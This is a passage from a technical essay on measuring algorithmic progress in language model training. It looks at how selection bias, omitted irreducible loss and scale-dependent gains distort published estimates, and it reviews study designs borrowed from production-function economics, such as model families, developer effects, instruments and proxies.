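The new data slope was 0.366. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) obtained 0.353 for a different text collection, assuming equal slopes for parameters and data.

Ho and colleagues found a data slope of 0.040, far below the 0.37 that Whitfill attributes to both Hoffmann's and Besiroglu's teams. Ho's team estimates progress by dividing the time coefficient by the slope, so Whitfill inferred, as a first pass, that their estimate is about nine times too high. However, the 0.37 figure comes only from Besiroglu's team. Using Hoffmann's figure would make the factor seven.

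If the logarithmic rate were overstated ninefold, data efficiency would have grown 1.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If the same factor applied to the overall rate of 0.99, efficiency would have grown 1.12-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given loss would have halved about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Dividing the rate by nine reduces that gain to about 3-fold, the ninth root of 22,000.

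Whitfill warned that the two slopes could differ for many reasons besides selection, but later authors have repeated the figure without this warning. Ho wrote in his newsletter post for Epoch AI that progress might be as much as nine times slower than his paper had estimated, and called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Gundlach and colleagues write that the correction may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude. Because they say this right after citing the 22,000-fold gain, a reader could easily think the corrected gain is 2,200-fold instead of threefold.

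### Why selection cannot explain the whole gap

Whitfill gets his ninefold figure by correcting the slope but keeping the time coefficient at 0.036, although his formula implies that selection biases both when datasets grow.

The calculations below apply his formula to the published coefficients, which neither he nor Ho and colleagues did. They use the estimated progress in data efficiency of 0.90 a year and the dataset growth of 0.95 a year inferred earlier from his simulation. For selection alone to flatten a true slope of 0.366 to 0.040, the coefficient would have to be −0.89, as already calculated. True progress would then be 0.90 − 0.89 × (0.90 + 0.95) = −0.75. That would mean developers got less than half as much out of each token each year as they had the year before, which is absurd.

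With a slope of 0.366, the growth in datasets alone should have lowered log loss by about 0.35 a year. In the fitted equation, the data term falls by only 0.074 a year, even including the contribution of better algorithms. Hidden quality has no trend by definition, so it cannot make up the difference. Something other than selection must be making the slope in this sample much flatter than in the experiments.

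The table shows what the true slope would have been at different rates of true progress if selection were the only source of error.

| True growth in data efficiency per year | Estimated slope ÷ true slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (no selection) | 1 | 0.040 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.76 | 0.053 |
| 1.1-fold | 0.57 | 0.070 |
| 1-fold (no progress) | 0.51 | 0.078 |
| 0.47-fold | 0.11 | 0.366 |

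If algorithms did not get worse, selection cut the slope by at most about half. The table also shows that progress could be overstated ninefold even if the true slope were only 0.07. A large overestimate therefore doesn't require a large difference between the slopes, and most of the ninefold gap must have some other cause.

These inputs are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress in data efficiency depends on the formula they fit. It is 1.90 when they add a separate effect for transformers, in which case selection could have cut the slope by at most 67% and the true slope could be no more than 0.09. It is 0.52 when they allow for similarities between models from the same paper, which lowers those limits to 35% and 0.05. Ho and colleagues do not report the growth in dataset size. If datasets grew half as fast as compute, or about 0.7 a year, the true slope could again be no more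 than about 0.09. All of these limits are far below 0.37.

### Irreducible loss as a rival explanation

The experimental formula includes an irreducible loss of 1.82, which the main formula of Ho and colleagues omits. This omission flattens a fitted slope even without selection. The next table shows by how much, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and assuming a model so large that adding parameters would not lower its loss. The first two rows are extrapolations to datasets smaller than any in the experiments.

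| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss | Slope of log total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.47 | 4.29 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 1.06 | 2.88 | 0.14 |
| 10 billion | 0.46 | 2.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 2.01 | 0.04 |

A straight line fitted to the logs of these four losses has a slope of 0.11, less than a third of the slope of the data term. All four losses come from one algorithm, so selection did not cause this difference. The difference would be smaller if the irreducible loss on the Wikipedia test text were lower. With an irreducible loss of 1, the line would have a slope of 0.15.

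Unlike selection, the omission has little effect on the estimate of progress, because it shrinks both the time coefficient and the slope. If the omission accounted for the whole gap, the estimate would need no correction.

Ho and colleagues noticed the gap themselves and considered two explanations. They preferred one based on the range of compute in their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of this range, Hoffmann's scaling law has nearly the same slope as the one Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, so the two laws are hard to distinguish with these data. The other explanation was that their model lacked a term for irreducible loss. They gave this little weight because adding the term left both scaling slopes unchanged, at 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data.

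But the fitted term for the larger WikiText collection was practically zero, so adding it could not have changed the slopes. Even its upper limit of 0.25 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.3, which would make encyclopedia articles almost perfectly predictable. The best models in the sample had a loss of about 1.9, so the true value could be anywhere below 1.9.

The explanation they preferred also depends on irreducible loss. Kaplan's law has no term for it, and its compute slope is 0.048. Hoffmann's law has a slope of 0.154 for the reducible part of the loss. Its slope for the total loss, calculated from the constants that Gundlach and colleagues list, averages 0.048 between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. The two laws have similar slopes in this range because the irreducible loss flattens Hoffmann's curve.

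Comparing slopes for the total loss makes the gap much smaller. Hoffmann's law has an average compute slope of 0.057 from 4 × 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues describe their slopes as equivalent to about 0.05 for compute. But parameters and data each grow only with roughly the square root of compute, so slopes of 0.068 and 0.040 imply a compute slope between 0.020 and 0.034. The remaining gap is roughly two- to threefold.

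Several things could account for the rest. More than half of the sample consists of older architectures, whose slopes may be flatter. The team also counted dataset size rather than tokens seen in training, and models trained on different text do not score comparably on the tests. Selection could also contribute. Halving the slope would be enough to erase all progress, so even the smaller gap leaves room for a serious overestimate. The slope comparison does not support a factor of nine, but it also does not show that Ho and colleagues' estimate is right.

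### Measuring innovations one at a time

Experiments can also measure progress without relying on a regression slope. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older or alternative version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They trained all versions on the same kind of web text and tuned the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model.

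Most of the savings were small:

- A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, improved efficiency 1.17-fold.
- Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order, improved it 1.44-fold.
- Replacing plain gradient descent with the optimiser AdamW improved it 1.67-fold.
- Rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it improved it 1.87-fold.
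- Changing how the learning rate declines during training made a difference of less than 5%.

The efficiency gains also overlapped. When the team restored four components of its transformer to older versions at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold drop predicted by multiplying their separate effects. The full change from an LSTM to the modern transformer increased efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. One possible reason is that the parts of a modern system suit each other, so putting one old component into it does more damage than that component did in its original setting. For example, Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, helps transformers, but many of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

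The University of Chicago team had found similar-sized gains in its own small tests, according to Epoch AI. Three innovations together improved the efficiency of a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by a factor of 3.5.

Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything, so they took estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (about 2-fold), better data (about 3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold saving gives about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is about 290 times larger, and the gap would probably be wider if these savings overlapped too.

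Selection that inflated the observational estimate would produce a shortfall like this. But the list of innovations is incomplete, and a small model may not benefit from all of them, so either could also explain the shortfall. The team investigated the second possibility by testing whether the gains grow with scale.

### Gains that grow with compute

In the scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest LSTM about half as much. The reducible part of the loss fell with compute at a slope of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the one with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. The gain from the newer components is scale-independent, meaning it is about the same at every scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is scale-dependent, and with these slopes it grows by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for every tenfold increase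 in compute.

Part of this growth is extrapolated. According to the published fit, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the harder loss target, where the transformer's advantage is 29-fold, and that is several times the compute used in the largest LSTM run.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Kaplan's law implied that a developer with more compute should mainly enlarge the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should instead increase parameters and data in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and a quarter of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. The older rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues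 calculated how much compute the correction saved, assuming that developers had followed the older rule.

They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, correcting the rule by a further factor of 3.7, and the scale-independent innovations by a further factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a log scale. MIT FutureTech, the team's laboratory, gave 91% in a summary of an earlier version, but that figure was for a larger scale, 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

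The extrapolation extends almost five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so small errors in the slopes can change the result a lot. The team varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% in either direction. In one version, it kept the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed only how the curve continued from there. In the other, it kept the curve's coefficient fixed, which is less realistic because it also changed the predicted losses within the measured range. The last column below spreads each total over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

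| Assumption about the slopes | Total gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Gap 25% smaller or larger, loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed | 485-fold to 35,860-fold | 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold |
| Gap 25% smaller or larger, coefficient fixed | 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold | 1.3-fold to 3.8-fold |

Even the narrower range includes 22,000-fold, so the reconstruction doesn't show whether Ho and colleagues overestimated or underestimated progress. The more robust result is that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout the range, but it depends on the LSTM being well configured. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rate and found that a version with two layers did worse. However, researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap.

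When Ho and colleagues added a separate transformer effect to the formula they fitted to observational data, the transformer was worth a 6.6-fold increase in compute at 10^22 FLOP. The interval was 3.2 to 28.2, far below the extrapolated value of 352. The extrapolation may be too steep. But in their formula, the transformer also has to lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the regression would attribute any benefit that grows with compute to compute itself.

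The benefits of other innovations may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. The advantage is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, compared with a constant twofold advantage in the reconstruction. *Notes* also cites a study in which the benefit of data filtering shrinks with scale until it is best not to filter.

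Experiments on newer methods have reached somewhat larger scales. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, the 2025 design was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 design, and the 2025 data was 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data. Multiplying these gains gives 44-fold, but changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains again overlapped when measured in compute, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because simply adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

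Their yearly rate is below 1.8-fold, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' original interval. If selection alone explained the difference, s would be about −0.23, or only −0.10 with the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. These comparisons are rough because the experiments cover different years and tests. Patel and Han also note that they used only public methods, and that some innovations mainly make very large training runs possible and save little compute in small ones. Both limitations would lower their estimate even without selection in the observational data.

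### Why there may be no single rate

Scale-dependent gains can look like a positive correlation between compute and algorithm quality, even if every developer uses the same algorithm. Giving a small developer ten times more compute would distinguish the two. If large developers have better algorithms, the small developer's performance would improve less than a regression on published models predicts, because it would still be using its worse algorithm. If everyone uses the same algorithm and it works better at scale, performance would improve as much as predicted. Giving the small developer a larger competitor's algorithm would help only in the first case.

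A sound method could correct for selection and recover the true rate of progress, g, but when gains depend on scale, there is no single rate to recover because the rate varies with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training with 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of algorithmic progress, or roughly 1.3-fold a year, while someone training with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have gained 2.1-fold a year from the same inventions. Both rates are correct, and their average would describe neither developer. As described earlier, the rate also depends on whether the reference is an LSTM or a transformer.

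Rising compute can therefore produce apparent progress without new inventions. Forethought used figures from the earlier version of the paper to calculate how much efficiency relative to an LSTM rose from 2017 to 2025. If compute grows as it did historically, the gain is 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

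*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example. Economists usually assume that capability equals algorithm quality, A, times training compute, T, so they calculate quality by dividing capability by compute. Suppose that capability is instead min(A, T) × T, so that an algorithm's quality counts only up to the amount of compute available. Dividing by T then gives min(A, T). While A exceeds T, measured quality would rise exactly as fast as compute, even if nobody invented anything, and would stop rising when compute stopped growing. The paper presents the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against the usual assumption, but such small training runs can't support that conclusion so firmly.

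Ho makes a similar objection in his newsletter post for Epoch AI, which is that whether gains depend on scale might depend on the scale examined. He also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Observational data have not settled whether progress depends on scale, partly because there are too few suitable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its direct comparisons lacked enough early models at widely different amounts of compute to test this.

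## Study designs that reduce the bias

Experiments that compare old and new algorithms have stayed far below the scale of leading models, so estimates of algorithmic progress at that scale still rely on models that developers chose to build. This selection causes a matching error when a study compares an older model that led in compute with a newer one that did not, and a slope error when a study misjudges how much performance improves with compute. Study designs differ in which of these errors they remove.

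### The cheapest model at each capability level

The simplest design needs no scaling slope. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line fitted to the log compute of these models over time gives the rate of progress. Epoch AI's newsletter post calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and lists a December 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher that uses it.

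Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from an index that averages ten tests, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. In the median of the twelve lines, required compute fell 16-fold per year, but the lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks its main result with much the same method. Its ten lines range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The estimate was 3-fold a year for models scoring between 0.9 and 1.2 on capability, and 400-fold for those scoring between 1.2 and 1.5.

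If all the models on a line had exactly the same capability, there would be no slope error, because no difference in performance would have to be converted into compute. In practice they are only roughly equal. The bands in the *Rosetta Stone* check are 0.3 units wide, which corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute at the study's average slope. In Scher's data, GPT-4 is the first model above 5, 10 and 15 points, but it scores 21.5, so those lines start with more compute than their thresholds required.

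A larger problem comes from following the cheapest model. At a fixed level of capability, the log compute that a model needs is

ln C = constant − g·t − ε

Among models of the same date that reach a given performance level, the one that used the least compute has the highest unmeasured algorithm quality. If one model reaches that level in the first year and ten reach it in the second, a trend line through the lowest-compute model of each year compares a single model with the best of ten. Part of the drop in compute can then come from having more models to choose from. Errors in recorded compute add to this effect, because a model whose recorded figure is too low is more likely to be chosen.

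The table shows the gain a researcher would typically measure over one year if true progress were 2.7-fold. It assumes that the first model has average quality and that hidden quality is normally distributed among the later models at that level. One column uses a standard deviation of 1.4 natural logs, which is roughly the figure, noise included, for the models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* The other column uses half that value.

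| Models reaching the level in the second year | Measured gain, standard deviation 0.7 | Measured gain, standard deviation 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 | 4.0-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 5 | 6.1-fold | 14-fold |
| 10 | 8.0-fold | 23-fold |
| 50 | 13-fold | 63-fold |

If ten models a year kept reaching the level, the one using the least compute would stay about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and required compute would fall at the true rate from then on. If the yearly number grew from ten to a hundred, the lowest-compute model would gain roughly another standard deviation, which is almost a factor of 4 with the larger spread. Growth in the number of models can therefore look like faster algorithmic progress. Eight of Scher's twelve lines also span less than a year, and expressing a one-off jump over a few months as a yearly rate makes it larger still.

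The first model on a line also affects its slope. Scher's 30,000-fold line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. That gap is a difference between two companies, like the one between Grok 4 and GPT-5. However, the line stays very steep without Grok 3, so that starting point alone does not explain the steepness. If the early leaders in compute instead had the best algorithms, a line would start from an unusually good model and understate progress.

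Tracking the cheapest model is right for some questions. Someone who wants to know when a capability will come within reach of a small budget cares about the most efficient developer, and having more developers does bring that date forward. But this approach probably overestimates g, the growth of average quality.

The *Rosetta Stone* study also held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose. This version has both errors. Each line starts with a model that was at the frontier and continues with later models that were trained on about the same compute but were behind the frontier. The median gain was 0.4 capability units a year. Converting that into an efficiency gain requires a slope of capability against compute, and the result is 7-fold with the slope from Llama 2 and 28-fold with the slope from Llama 3.1.

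### Slopes from model families

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes its slope from the three Llama generations described earlier, in which models with the same training recipe have nearly the same hidden quality. Let k be the gain in capability per natural log of compute. A model's score is then

capability = constant + k·(ln C + g·t + ε)

Within a family, t and ε stay fixed, so a line through its members has slope k. The researcher then applies this slope to models from all developers. Suppose the models' average log compute grows by δ each year and their average hidden quality changes by m. Average capability then grows by k·(δ + g + m) a year. Subtracting k·δ for the growth in compute and dividing by k leaves g + m.

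If m is zero, this removes both errors, however strongly compute and hidden quality are correlated among models of the same date. The slope no longer depends on which developers have the most compute, and better and worse developers cancel out in each year's average.

In the study's results, the estimate now depends heavily on k. The last two rows come from regressions on all models with compute figures, and the slope in the last row follows from the published coefficients.

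| Models used for the slope | Slope k | Estimated efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6-fold |
| All models, without release date | 0.22 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| All models, with release date | about 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

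Nearly all of the difference between the families comes from the slope, k. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which 0.30 came from algorithms in the central estimate. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growth of about 1.5 in natural logs, or 4.5-fold a year, close to the 5-fold rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Estimated algorithmic progress per year, in natural logs, is then 0.55/k − 1.5. Changing only k gives 3.5-fold for Llama 2, 4.7-fold for LLaMA and 22-fold for Llama 3.1, almost the same as the published figures.

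The *Rosetta Stone* team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it. Each family has only four models, so an estimate meant to describe the whole field takes its slope from twelve models from one company. Griliches and Mairesse (1995) describe a similar difficulty in *Production Functions*, where economists trying to escape this kind of bias turned to "thinner and thinner slices of data", which made other problems worse. When the team stopped excluding distilled models, it could add one more family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The central estimate changed only from 6-fold to 5-fold.

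Sharing a recipe also does not hold hidden quality completely constant. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on roughly the same 15 trillion tokens. According to the loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, this is close to the best use of compute for the large model, but the small one used about 5.5 times as much compute as it would have needed to reach the same loss with a better balance of parameters and tokens. In this sense the larger model has higher hidden quality, and a line through the two is about 40% too steep. Correcting this would make the flattest of the three slopes even flatter and raise the estimate of progress based on it. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the experiments behind the formula, so only its direction deserves much weight.

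### What pooling all models does to the slope

The regressions on all models don't rely on only twelve models, but they let hidden quality vary. *Rosetta Stone* predicts that leaving out the release date will make the slope too steep and the estimate of progress too low. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line through all of them attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute. As predicted, the slope is 0.22 instead of 0.168, and estimated progress is 2.7-fold instead of 6-fold. Most of this error comes from leaving out the date and would occur even if all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date.

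Including the date removes that error but leaves the one that Whitfill described, whose direction depends on the selection coefficient, s. The slope drops to about 0.12 and estimated progress rises to 20-fold. If the average family slope of 0.168 is right, 1 + s is 0.12/0.168, and s is about −0.26 when calculated from unrounded slopes. With true progress of 6-fold and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the bias formula predicts an estimate of about 20-fold, matching the regression.

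This comparison is one of the few ways to estimate s from published results. The estimate is negative, which agrees with the evidence on errors in recorded compute, and distillation is unlikely to be the main cause because the team excluded models it knew to be distilled. But the estimate depends on which model family has the right slope. Llama 2's slope gives an s of −0.38, while Llama 3.1's gives 0.03, or practically no selection. The team compared the 20-fold figure with its other results and took their broad similarity as a sign that the estimates have some merit. The intervals do overlap, but the central estimates differ threefold, which is a large gap to overlook.

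### Why frontier models may break the condition

The family method recovers g only if hidden quality has no trend in the sample. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate may not meet this condition, because it follows models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out. The first model in any data set is at the frontier whatever its quality, but later ones have to beat every earlier model, including those from a growing number of competitors, so their average hidden quality may rise. If it rose by 0.2 natural logs a year, true progress of 4.9-fold a year would be estimated as 6-fold.

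Hidden quality at the frontier could also fall over time. A developer can set a record through better algorithms or more compute, so if a few companies pull far ahead in compute, they can keep setting records with average algorithms.

Choosing models by their efficiency is riskier. When the team followed the models with the highest estimated algorithm quality at each date, the central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. Selecting the best from a growing number of models would be expected to raise the estimate, as in the design that follows the cheapest models.

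Sampling the same developers every year would reduce the bias, though their lead over everyone else could still change. Researchers could also track a fixed percentile of estimated quality, such as the median or the 90th. The best of a hundred models is usually better than the best of ten, but the 90th percentile does not rise merely because there are more models. It would still drift if the developers who disclose their compute became more or less typical of the field.

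### Developer effects

A regression on all models can also include a constant for each developer, as in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. These constants absorb the lasting part of each developer's hidden quality, so a company that always has both the best algorithms and the most chips no longer biases the slope. If many weak developers enter the field, their low constants also keep them from making algorithmic progress look slower.

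The slope now comes from comparing models by the same developer, so only selection among those models can bias it. The bias is positive if a developer keeps its best methods for its largest models, and negative if its small models are trained using the large ones. Either bias could be large, since a 41-fold efficiency gap remains in that study after adjusting for developer and date. A constant for each developer also cannot account for changes in that developer's lead over time. If a developer improves its algorithms and buys many more chips in the same year, the regression still attributes part of the algorithmic improvement to the chips.

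Economists have used the same technique since the 1950s, comparing each firm with itself over time. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, judged that it had not worked well in practice, often giving implausibly low estimates of how much capital contributes. They suggest this may be because productivity changes over time, or because comparing firms only with themselves magnifies measurement error.

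Measurement error could be a serious problem in AI. As calculated earlier, compute figures with a 90% interval of a factor of 10 give an s of −0.29. Suppose that half of the variance in true detrended compute lies between developers. If the errors vary from model to model, developer constants remove that half of the variance but none of the error, so s falls to −0.45. With true progress of 2.7-fold and compute growing at 1.4, the estimate would rise from 7.2-fold to 19-fold. Developer constants would remove errors that are the same for all of a developer's models, along with the developer's lasting advantage. Developer effects can therefore reduce or increase the total bias, depending on how accurate the compute figures are.

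### Instruments

The difficulty with fixed effects led economists to look for other remedies. Zellner, Kmenta and Dreze, discussing the production model in Marschak and Andrews's *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (1944), quote a description of technical efficiency as depending on "the technical knowledge, the will, effort and luck of a given entrepreneur". They represent it by a multiplier that differs between firms with otherwise identical production functions. Hidden quality enters the equations here in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise compares algorithmic progress to productivity growth, which economists measure as the growth in output that inputs do not explain.

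An instrument is something that changes a firm's use of an input for reasons unrelated to the firm's productivity. Whitfill suggests finding one that changes developers' compute without changing their algorithm quality, but does not name a candidate. The researcher would compare developers the instrument affected with those it did not affect, and divide the difference in performance by the difference in log compute.

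Suppose that some event changes the affected developers' log compute by c and their hidden quality by d. Their capability then changes by k·(c + d), and dividing by c gives a slope of

k·(1 + d/c)

The ratio d/c replaces s in the bias formula. A valid instrument needs d to be zero. It also needs a large c, because when c is small, even a slight effect on quality causes a large error, and the estimate is imprecise. The event also must not affect test scores in any other way, for example by changing how long a model reasons before it answers.

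**Chip prices.** Input prices are the traditional instrument, but they need to differ between firms. Ackerberg and colleagues report two doubts about such differences. A firm may pay more because it buys better inputs, or less because it gets a bulk discount. Both could happen with chips and data centres. If the largest customers also tend to have better algorithms, the price is correlated with unobserved algorithm quality. Changes in the market price over time don't help, because they affect all developers at once and the regression already controls for the date.

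**Delivery delays.** A late shipment of chips looks more promising as an instrument if its timing is a surprise and the supplier does not favour its best customers. But a developer can respond by waiting. If it trains the planned model three months late, its compute hasn't changed, so c is zero, and its researchers have had three more months to improve the algorithm. If it trains on time with fewer chips, the delay works as an instrument only if the training recipe was already final. If the delay also held up experiments, the developer would have worse algorithms as well as less compute, and the estimated slope would be too steep.

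The best case would be a fault at a data centre that stops a run early, after the developer has made all decisions about the algorithm. Such faults are probably rare, and the developer would usually resume the run or never publish the model. A study that used only published models would then reintroduce selection bias.

**Export controls.** American restrictions have limited Chinese developers' access to chips since October 2022, so c is probably large. But d may not be zero, because scarcity may push developers towards more efficient designs or limit the experiments they can run. If the controls cut compute eightfold and led developers to double their efficiency, d/c would be −0.33. With true progress of 2.7-fold and compute growing at 1.4, the instrument would then give an estimate of 9-fold. The controls also applied to a whole country at once, so anything else that changed for Chinese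 developers after 2022, such as the quality of the models they could learn from, would look like an effect of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found algorithms that work well at large scale precisely because they were increasing compute. This would affect nearly every candidate design. If researchers choose what to work on based on the compute they expect to have, a lasting change in compute also changes the algorithms. An unexpected change to one run is less prone to this bias because researchers have no time to adapt.

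### Proxies for hidden quality

Another approach tries to infer a firm's hidden productivity from its decisions. *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) used investment. The method assumes that a firm's investment depends only on its existing capital and its hidden productivity, and that a more productive firm with the same capital always invests more. Two firms with equal capital and equal investment must then be equally productive, so a researcher can compare them and attribute any difference in output to other inputs, such as labour, or to luck. The resulting estimates differed markedly from those of traditional methods. *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables* (Levinsohn and Petrin, 2000) showed that intermediate inputs, such as materials, can serve the same purpose.

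For AI developers, the proxy could be spending on experiments or orders for new chips. It would work only if hidden quality were the one unobserved reason why developers with the same resources spend different amounts, but spending also depends on access to investors, export controls and a parent company's plans. The proxy must also either always rise or always fall as quality improves. In the demand model described earlier, the direction depends on whether the price elasticity is above or below 1, and if it is near 1, chip orders would contain almost no information about algorithms.

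Ackerberg and colleagues found a further problem that arises if firms choose labour from the same information as investment. Firms with equal capital, investment and productivity then employ the same amount of labour, so no variation remains from which to estimate labour's effect on output. The researchers proposed including labour when inferring productivity and estimating its effect at a later step.

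The original problem would arise in AI if training compute depended only on a developer's resources and algorithm quality. Two developers with the same resources and spending on experiments would then train at the same scale, so comparing them would not help estimate the slope. The method needs training compute to also vary for some other reason, such as an accident of scheduling, that does not affect the proxy.

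Economists still rely on methods that infer productivity from an adjustable input. Miles-Touya (2025) calls this approach dominant and proposes checking whether the results depend on which input the researcher uses, since they should not if the assumptions hold. A study of AI could try staff numbers and experiment compute in turn, and different slopes would suggest that the assumptions fail. Too few developers currently publish either figure for this check.

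The most useful proxy may be the small trial runs that developers already use to judge a recipe. If each developer published the score of one small model trained with its final recipe, a researcher could subtract that score from the large model's. The effects of date and hidden quality would cancel, leaving k times the difference in log compute. Each pair would be a family of two models, and pairs from thirty developers would give a much broader basis for estimating the slope than twelve Llama models.

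### Assigning compute at random

Whitfill also suggests experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. Random assignment makes compute unrelated to hidden quality on average, so s is zero apart from chance, but differences in quality still add noise. Suppose researchers randomly raised or lowered each training run's compute by about 25%, and hidden quality had a standard deviation of 1.4. Estimating the slope with a standard error of 10% would then take about 4,000 models. If they instead multiplied or divided compute by 3.2, making the high and low assignments differ tenfold, about 150 models would be enough. Competing companies are unlikely to agree to either experiment.

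Training the same recipe at several scales is far more efficient, because hidden quality then hardly varies between the models being compared. A study could take four recipes from different years and train each with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, for a total of about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is roughly 310,000 hours on H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, or about one and a half times what gpt-oss-20b took. The study would measure the slope and the gains between recipes at scales 100 to 10,000 times larger than in the experiments that compared public recipes from 2019 to 2025. These scales are still well short of the frontier, since a single run at the scale of Grok-3 uses about a thousand times as much compute as the whole study.

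Such a study also needs recipes that represent the developers of their time. If one recipe comes from a leading company and another from a university, the difference between them reflects hidden differences in quality between the developers as well as progress. Using recipes from several developers in each year would reduce this problem, but companies would have to share old training data, which they may no longer have or may not want to release.

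### Reporting a range

A researcher who cannot measure s can still report what the estimate implies for a range of values of s. If the estimated yearly efficiency gain is g and compute grows by a factor of c each year, the bias formula gives an implied yearly gain of (gc)^(1 + s) / c.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, gives a 20-fold estimate from all its models. If compute grew fivefold a year, the product of the two is 100, and an s of −0.2 gives 100^0.8/5, or about 8-fold. The table applies the rule to the central estimate and to both ends of its 95% interval.

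| Selection coefficient s | True gain per year if the estimate is 7-fold | If it is 20-fold | If it is 40-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| −0.3 | 2.4-fold | 5.0-fold | 8.2-fold |
| −0.2 | 3.4-fold | 8.0-fold | 14-fold |
| −0.1 | 4.9-fold | 13-fold | 24-fold |
| 0 | 7-fold | 20-fold | 40-fold |
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 32-fold | 68-fold |

The values from −0.4 to 0.1 span slightly more than the range found by comparing the slope for all models with the slopes for the three Llama families. With these values, progress could be anywhere from 3.2-fold to 32-fold a year because of selection alone, and adding the sampling uncertainty widens this to between 1.7-fold and 68-fold. The growth rate of compute matters much less. With the 4.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the range for the central estimate would be 3.4-fold to 31-fold.

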